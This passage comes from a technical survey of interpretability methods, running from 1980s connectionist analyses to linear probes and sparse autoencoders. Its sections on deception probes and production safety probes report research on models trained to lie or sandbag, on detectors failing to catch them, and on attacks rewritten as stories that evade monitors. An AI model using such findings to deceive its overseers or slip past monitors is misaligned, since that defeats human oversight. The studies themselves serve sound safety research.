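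Elman ran pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". These two sentences separated along the second component at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer affects what can follow. This timing is good evidence that the component carries the subject's number. It is weaker evidence for a general singular–plural feature, because the test sentences used only the nouns "boy" and "boys" and so don't show whether the component also separates "cat" from "cats".

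Other components carried other parts of the grammar. The fourth separated nouns from verbs. The first and third together separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that can't have one. The first and eleventh together marked how deeply a clause was embedded in other clauses, although this code became unreliable after about three levels. The amount of variation along a direction is a poor guide to its importance. Ten components accounted for more variation than the eleventh, so a researcher who kept only the largest few would have missed part of the code for embedding.

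In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the depth of a clause doesn't affect which word can come next. The network could have treated the second relative clause as a repeat of the first, but it represented the two clauses with different patterns. Elman concluded that such networks keep information about context even where their behaviour doesn't depend on it. Finding clause depth in the hidden units therefore doesn't show that the network needs it for that sentence. Elman also didn't test whether shifting the hidden activations along the second component would make the network predict the wrong form of the verb.

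Elman pointed out that principal component analysis is linear and may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation. Principal components are also always perpendicular, so they can't match the directions of all the features in superposition.

### Contributions to the output

An active unit has little influence if its outgoing weight is close to zero. Sanger proposed in 1989 to analyse weights and activations together. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe it, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit is the product

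contribution = weight × activation × sign of the target

where the sign is +1 if the output unit should be on for that input and −1 if it should be off. Positive contributions push the output towards the right answer. A unit with activation 0.1 and weight 4 contributes 0.4, about as much as a unit with activation 0.9 and weight 0.5, although neither the weights nor the activations alone would suggest that they matter equally.

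Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then took slices through this three-dimensional table. The slice for one output unit shows which hidden units jointly contribute to it, and the slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to. He summarised each slice by its principal components.

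Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units during training and connect them directly to the outputs. Three networks learned to compare sums and products with a given number. They differed in size and in the components they produced, but all three separated the problems by answer (greater, less or equal) and by operation (addition or multiplication).

A flaw appeared on a harder task, in which the networks had to tell apart two interlocking spirals. Every point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, and the components did not distinguish the two points, even though they need opposite answers. Multiplying by the sign of the target can cause this. If a unit contributes +2 to the output for one point and −2 for its mirror image, both values become +2 after this multiplication. Shultz and Elman suggested leaving the sign out, since the network has no access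 to the target when it processes an input. Without the sign, however, the analysis can't separate helpful contributions from harmful ones.

Even a large contribution may make no practical difference. Suppose the output unit uses the S-shaped function common at the time, which converts any total input to a value between 0 and 1. A total input of 8 gives an output of 0.9997. Removing a unit that contributes 3 lowers the total to 5, but the output is still 0.993. A unit's contribution is calculated for only one step of the network, so researchers need an experiment to find out what happens without the unit.

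### Removing units to measure their relevance

In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit by such an experiment:

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i

Researchers argued that large outgoing weights are an unreliable sign of a hidden unit's importance. The effects of several connections can cancel, the receiving units may already be fully on or off, or the unit may have almost the same activation for every input, so a constant could replace it.

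Testing every unit on every training example was slow, so they used an approximation. They multiplied each unit's activation by an imaginary gate, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 if the unit is removed. Back-propagation computes for all units at once how fast the error changes as each gate begins to close, and they used this rate to estimate the unit's relevance. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, class this as a sensitivity calculation. It measures the effect of weakening a unit slightly and assumes that removing it completely would have a proportional effect.

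In a simple test, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct output, so the first input alone was enough to predict it. The trained weights still followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The first input's relevance was 5.36 and the second's was close to zero, but someone who read only the weights would have concluded that the second input mattered.

In another test, the measure of error determined which hidden unit appeared more relevant. A network with two hidden units learned a rule that covers 15 of 16 cases and an exception that covers one, using one unit for each. The estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. When Mozer and Smolensky used squared error, the usual choice in training, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Squared error hardly changes when an output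 is already near its target. The network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best, so they added little to the estimate and the exception dominated it.

Mozer and Smolensky also used relevance to simplify networks, by repeatedly removing the least relevant unit and retraining. One network sorted trains into eastbound and westbound by seven features and relied on nearly all of them, though either of two pairs of features is enough for the task. Trimming led to one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random removal would do so 9.5% of the time. The result is a short, correct rule, but it describes the retrained network and doesn't show how the original network used its larger set of features.

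Researchers were surprised at how often a network kept performing well after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. The unit may have done nothing, or other units may have done the same job, as with the six redundant neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Which audit questions the early methods answered

These researchers best answered the question of whether a network represents a given feature. They showed that trained networks encode generation, vowels and grammatical number, although nobody had assigned units to these features.

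These early studies only partly established what individual units represented. Hinton could check a unit against every person in his small data set, while Elman relied on a few chosen sentences. Rosenberg's spelling counts were the strongest test of a label in this early work, and they weakened the case for that label.

Early studies mostly left open whether the networks used the features found in their hidden units. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) still relied on clustering, principal components, and other methods that describe hidden activations without changing them. Mozer and Smolensky did intervene, but by removing whole units. In a network like NETtalk, where most units take part in several regularities, removing a unit shows that it matters but not which concept it matters for. Testing a concept would require removing its direction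 from the activations and leaving the rest of the pattern in place.

No one came close to interpreting all of a network's hidden units. Even in the family-tree network, Hinton gave specific meanings to only three of the six units for people, and he did not interpret the two later hidden layers, which combine the person with the relationship.

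## Reading a named concept with a linear probe

To use a linear probe, a researcher names a concept and then trains a classifier to find it in the hidden activations. The connectionists mostly worked in the opposite order, looking for structure in the activations before naming it. Probes take little work to build and run, but their scores are easy to misread.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes that a text is in French. The procedure has five steps:

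1. Collect texts and label each one 1 (French) or 0 (not French).
2. Choose a layer and a token position. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 1,600 candidate vectors in the residual stream alone. Researchers often take the last token or average over all tokens.
3. Run the texts through the model and save the chosen activation vectors. The model's own weights stay as they are.
4. Fit the probe's weights to part of the data.
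5. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of texts that played no part in the fitting or in the choice of layer.

The last step is essential because activation vectors are so long. If each vector has 4,000 entries, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training texts is not evidence that the probe has found the concept.

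The most common kind is the logistic probe. It turns an activation vector x into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a direction, w·x is the projection on it, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training texts, where y is the label. If w·x + b is 2, then p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the text is French and 2.13 if it isn't, so confident mistakes cost the most. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

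A simpler method needs no training. The difference-of-means direction is the average vector of the French texts minus the average vector of the others:

w = mean(x | y = 1) − mean(x | y = 0)

The two methods give the same direction if the activations within each class spread equally in every direction. They give different directions when another feature varies strongly and overlaps with the concept. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network adds (1, 0) for French and (3, 3) for formal language.

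| Text | Activation vector | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal English | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Formal English | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Informal French | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Formal French | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |

The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly what the network adds for French. But it cannot fully separate these texts by language, because formal English scores higher than informal French. A logistic probe with a weak penalty learns a direction close to (1, −1), which cancels the effect of formality and separates the languages perfectly. The logistic probe is therefore usually better for detecting a concept, though the difference of means can be a better guess at what to add or remove in a causal test.

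### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe can also fail when the activations contain all the information it needs. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a tiny language in which each string is w or l, then i or e, then g or r. Only two of the eight strings, "wig" and "leg", are words.

Suppose a network has one unit for each letter in each position. Every string then has its own pattern over six units, so the code loses no information. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and adds up the weights of the active ones. Together, the words "wig" and "leg" have the same letters in the same positions as the non-words "weg" and "lig", so the two pairs must have the same total score. If both words score above the threshold, at least one of the non-words does too, whatever the weights are.

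Units for pairs of letters solve the problem. With weights of +1 on a "wi" unit, +1 on an "le" unit and −1 on the "r" unit, both words score 1 and no other string scores above 0. The pair units only put information already present in the string into a form that a weighted sum can use.

The failure isn't obvious from the probe's accuracy. A linear probe on the single-letter units can get seven of the eight strings right by recognising "wig" and rejecting everything else, but rejecting every string would already get six right. A researcher who saw 88% accuracy might conclude that the network encodes the concept weakly, although it encodes every string perfectly.

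A failed linear probe thus rules out only one form of code in one place. The next layer of the network might combine the letters into pairs, and a probe there would succeed. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong token or collected too few examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) therefore treat the best score among the probes they tried as a lower bound on what an auditor with the same resources could achieve.

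### Why a successful probe can mislead

One remedy for such failures is a nonlinear probe, such as a small network with hidden units. It could build the "wi" and "le" units itself and classify every string correctly. But the probe would then compute part of the classification, so its success would show less about the network under study. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

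Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech from those vectors. For comparison, they built a control task from the same words and the same 45 tags:

1. Assign each distinct word a random tag. "Cat" might get tag 17, which it then keeps in every sentence.
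2. Train a probe of the same design to predict the random tags.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only learn them word by word. High accuracy on the control task shows that the probe has enough capacity to memorise, so it could have learned the real task by memorising too.

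| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the control task shows that the large nonlinear probe could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced accuracy very little and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

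Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and this alone may account for its small lead in accuracy.

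That explanation also shows a weakness of the method, because accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone can explain success on a control task. Its prompting method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

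Control tasks with random labels also can't detect a probe that reads the wrong property. Suppose that in the earlier example all the English training texts are informal and all the French ones are formal. The difference of means is now (4, 3), and a logistic probe finds the same direction. The English training texts score 0 and the French ones 25. With a threshold halfway between, at 12.5, the probe classifies formal English, which scores 21, as French and informal French, which scores 4, as English. A held-out test won't reveal the error if its texts come from the same collection, and selectivity could still be high, since the probe isn't memorising anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is too strong, because the activations may encode only a correlated property.

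A researcher who can guess the correlated property can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether copying a state into another run of the model (patching) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between the states and their labels.

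The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat the position control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they read more than position. Ruling out other correlated properties would require separate controls.

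### Probes for deception

Lying is one of the concepts that auditors would most like to read from a model's activations. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes for it on pairs of prompts that contrast honesty with deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites their AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill's team also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute replicated the work for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

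The larger question is whether such a probe detects lies unlike those in its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data sets. They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each response and trained a logistic probe on role-playing scenarios only. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

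The activations did contain the missing information. Probes trained directly on the new sets reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, even when Yoo and Skapars restricted them to the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing data. So they searched these components for a subset that would transfer. They used labelled examples from the new sets to choose the components, but fitted the probe's weights only to the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations. The original probe had apparently relied on surface features of role-play, much as the French probe above relied on formality.

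A real audit has no labelled examples of the unknown kind of lie, so Yoo and Skapars used a language model to describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples and to rate how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

Kumar's results suggest that a probe may not even detect lying in the data it was trained on. He asked four Gemma 3 models factual questions with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely, and trained a probe at each layer on the last token of the answer. The best probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. But when told to answer falsely, the models still answered correctly 29–41% of the time. The probes in the 4B and 27B models distinguished these correct answers from honest ones as well as they distinguished actual lies. Kumar concludes that the probes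 detect the state a model is in under a deceptive prompt. That state could be an intention to deceive, or merely a trace of the instruction.

These probes also transferred badly. In the 27B model, the probe for instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.15, far below chance, on a benchmark of answers that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. Honest answers mostly scored as more deceptive than the lies. Flipping the probe's sign wouldn't work in general, because the same transfer gave 0.75 in the 12B model. Answering in a different style, such as like a pirate or in slang, also reduced the 27B probe to chance. This was easier to fix, since training the probe on four styles gave an average of 0.98 on four others.

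Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. The better evidence for this is the failed transfers, which suggest that different kinds of deception don't share one direction. Kumar also cites the scores of only 0.61–0.80 from probes limited to the first principal component, but these don't rule out a single direction, because a logistic probe on all the units also reads a single direction and was nearly perfect. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and Elman had already found variation to be a poor guide to importance.

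Labeling statements as lies is also difficult. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a probe that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

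They therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model assumes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, and its reasoning cites the user's gender as the reason. But it answers that it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers (0.5 is chance). When the original models were prompted to lie, the median scores were 0.81–0.85. On models trained to lie, a probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' and a classifier based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model lied, scored 0.65. A language model that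 read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

More access to a model doesn't necessarily help an auditor detect unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and varied the number of layers, the amount of data and the size of the probe. On familiar kinds of lies, access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit. On kinds missing from the training data, additional layers sometimes made the detector worse, while larger probes continued to help. A larger probe may be less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, but selectivity matters less to an auditor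 who only wants to catch lies than to one who wants to know how the model encodes them.

### Probes that screen real traffic

Companies that run language models want to detect harmful requests among millions of harmless ones. At that scale, even an excellent probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are harmful, and that a probe catches 99% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

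- It catches 99 of the 100 harmful inputs.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which is 9,999.
- Of the 10,098 alarms, fewer than 1% are correct.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms on the million inputs to be correct.

A common solution is to use the probe to select inputs for a second check that takes more compute. If a second classifier confirms 95% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones, about 94 true and 100 false alarms remain. This works only if the classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

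*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in which a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The final score combines the outputs of both. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment, where it processed production traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

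The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. In tests on an earlier Claude model, the probe's scores also agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes the probe useful to combine with the second stage.

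Training a probe to monitor a response while the model writes it is harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange has a harmless opening, the probe is trained to score the opening as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm.

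Long prompts can also make a probe fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts but 99% in very long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score +5 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

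Taking the highest running average of the token scores reduced the misses on long prompts to 2%. But the probe now flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that transforms each activation vector with a small nonlinear network, then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

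When setting the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. They found that sending only the uncertain cases to a language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Attackers who adapt can still evade these probes. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

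## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs only activation vectors, whereas a linear probe also needs a named concept and labelled examples. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. Researchers then work out what each direction represents.

### Encoder, latents and decoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to output the same vector that it receives. The hidden layer is the list of latents, and it is usually much longer than the list of units in the layer under study. For an activation vector x, the calculation goes as follows:

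1. The encoder reads x along a direction e_i for each latent i and adds a constant b_i. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The latent's activation is z_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i).
2. The decoder has a direction d_i of its own for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results: x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant vector.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average loss, |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

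The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so a latent stays active only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off that λ controls. A large λ leaves few latents active but loses information, while a small λ reconstructs the vector accurately but leaves so many latents active that they become hard to interpret.

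Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder directions or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every d_i, without making the code any sparser.

The earlier example of three features in two units shows how this works. The features A, B and C have directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has found all three and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, with b_i = −0.2 for each latent, c = 0 and λ = 0.4. If only A is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0):

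| Step | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of (2, 0) on the direction | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| After adding −0.2 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| After ReLU | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder outputs 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, for a total loss of 0.76. A perfect reconstruction would need an activation of 2 and have a total loss of 0.80, so training favors the activation that is too low. This effect, called shrinkage, makes an SAE with an L1 penalty systematically underestimate how active a feature is.

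The same loss can also favour a latent for something that isn't a feature. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). Latents A and B can reach a loss of 0.64 at best, with each at 0.6. A single new latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could reach 0.36. If the two features often occur together, an SAE with room for a fourth latent may therefore use that latent for the pair, although the network has only A, B and C. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, concede that this objective is only a proxy for interpretability and that they don't know how best to balance its two terms.

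### Variants of the method

Most later designs change how the SAE decides which latents are active. The table applies three rules to the same four readings.

| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the rule | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

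A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because K already limits the number of active latents, the loss doesn't need the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the text is. BatchTopK instead limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

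A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activations, so strong and weak activations are penalized equally. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that rounding weak activations down to zero could make a latent respond more specifically to its concept without much damage to the reconstruction.

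Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that the first 1,000 latents, for example, have to rebuild the vector as well as they can without the others, then the first 4,000, and so on up to the full list. The early latents therefore have to cover general concepts, which a long list might otherwise break into fragments. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a fairly small change that seems to have made substantial progress on some known faults of SAEs.

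Transcoders and crosscoders differ from SAEs in what they decompose. A transcoder uses the vector that enters part of the model, usually an MLP block, to predict the vector that comes out, so its latents describe a step of the computation instead of a state. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, or of two different models. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models spread many features over several layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer would find only part of each. They consider this problem fundamental, and crosscoders address it.

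Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) describe TopK SAEs with a one-layer encoder and decoder as a common choice, often with small changes to prevent latents from becoming permanently inactive. They count transcoders as part of the same family. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU design.

It isn't clear how much the newer designs improve an auditor's results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight designs by using their latents to detect named concepts. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, and all were trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With ample data, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

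### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

In the autumn of 2023, two groups published the results that made SAEs popular. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. To measure how readable a latent is, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples and then predict its activation on other text. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

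By this measure, latents were far more readable on average than single units, random directions, principal components or independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent). The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one, and the scores were modest. The first five latents listed for one early layer, not selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent for the letter "W" and words beginning with it did well, while the one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" did worse than chance.

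Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents locate a behaviour precisely. They used sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They changed the name, recorded the latents' new activations at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, and edited the original run to match, a few latents at a time. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's prediction equally close to its prediction for the changed sentence. SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty rebuilt the activations less accurately, so editing their latents ultimately could not bring the prediction as close.

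In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and closely studied one with 4,096 latents. They argue that its typical latent is interpretable.

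They had first tried to avoid the problem by training language models whose neurons would be readable from the start. Forcing most neurons to stay silent removed superposition, but the remaining neurons still mixed concepts. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common features, one at a time. Each feature determines the next token:

- If the neuron switches on for one feature only, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
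- If the neuron switches on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A language model predicts text better when a neuron responds to several unrelated features than when it responds to only one, so training produces such neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore decided to decompose the model's activations after training rather than change the model.

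*Towards Monosemanticity* uses an SAE instead of a more powerful method partly because an SAE can handle billions of vectors. Another reason was the concern that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't read. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features that share units. An auditor who wants to know what information the model can use therefore has reason to prefer the SAE, though one who only wants to know what information is present might prefer the stronger method.

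In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Latents on the list | Share that never activated on 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% |
| About 4 million | 35% |
| About 34 million | 65% |

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance among the activation vectors. The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Amplifying this latent led the model to identify itself as the bridge.

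The latents were not just copies of the model's neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also rated the latents as more interpretable than the neurons. Templeton and colleagues judged that the neurons they inspected typically responded to several unrelated things, but Cammarata's more recent readings of other models cast doubt on that judgment.

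The latents found were far from a complete list of the model's concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a name that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents.

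A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City. Even so, they thought it quite likely that their list of features was "orders of magnitude short", and they estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet.

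A good reconstruction also does not prove that the latents match the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from known features. In the paper's conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the test shows that an SAE can explain as much variance as Templeton and colleagues' did and still miss most of the features.

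### Latents and learned microfeatures

Like the learned microfeatures of the 1980s, a latent is produced by training, and nobody assigns its meaning. Hinton had to look at which people activated a unit in his family-tree network to infer that it encoded generation. A researcher who labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" also infers its meaning from the inputs that activate it, but leaves far more possible inputs unchecked.

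But Hinton's unit was part of the network that answered the questions, and it acquired its role because that role reduced errors about relatives. A latent belongs to a second network, which researchers trained on the language model's activations. The language model itself doesn't compute z_i anywhere. The latent acquired its role because it helps to rebuild activation vectors. A direction can do that even if no later layer of the model uses it, so a latent is weaker evidence of use than a hidden unit is.

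The number of latents is also the researcher's choice. Hinton's network had six units for people, and an auditor could examine all of them. Bricken and colleagues described the same 512 neurons with lists of latents of very different lengths, none of which is the correct list. Longer lists tend to split a latent into narrower ones, and two training runs on the same activations can produce different lists.

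In both cases, the penalty affects whether a function is split across units. Hinton's weight decay penalty was lower when two units shared a function than when one carried it. Two latents with the same direction, each at half strength, incur the same L1 penalty as one at full strength. A penalty on the number of active latents is higher for the pair. An auditor who finds two latents for one concept should therefore check which penalty the researchers used before concluding that the model draws a distinction.

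Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Smith and colleagues think current SAEs are clearly far from finding a model's true concepts, and they doubt that such concepts exist.

### Latents against probes on named concepts

Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed to judge SAEs by whether they help with a practical task. They chose probing for a named concept. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns, especially when examples are few or badly labelled. A probe on a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. They tested the idea as follows:

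1. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.
2. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and saved the activation vector of the last token at layer 20.
3. They passed the vectors through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic probe to them.
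4. For comparison, they trained five standard types of classifier directly on the activation vectors.
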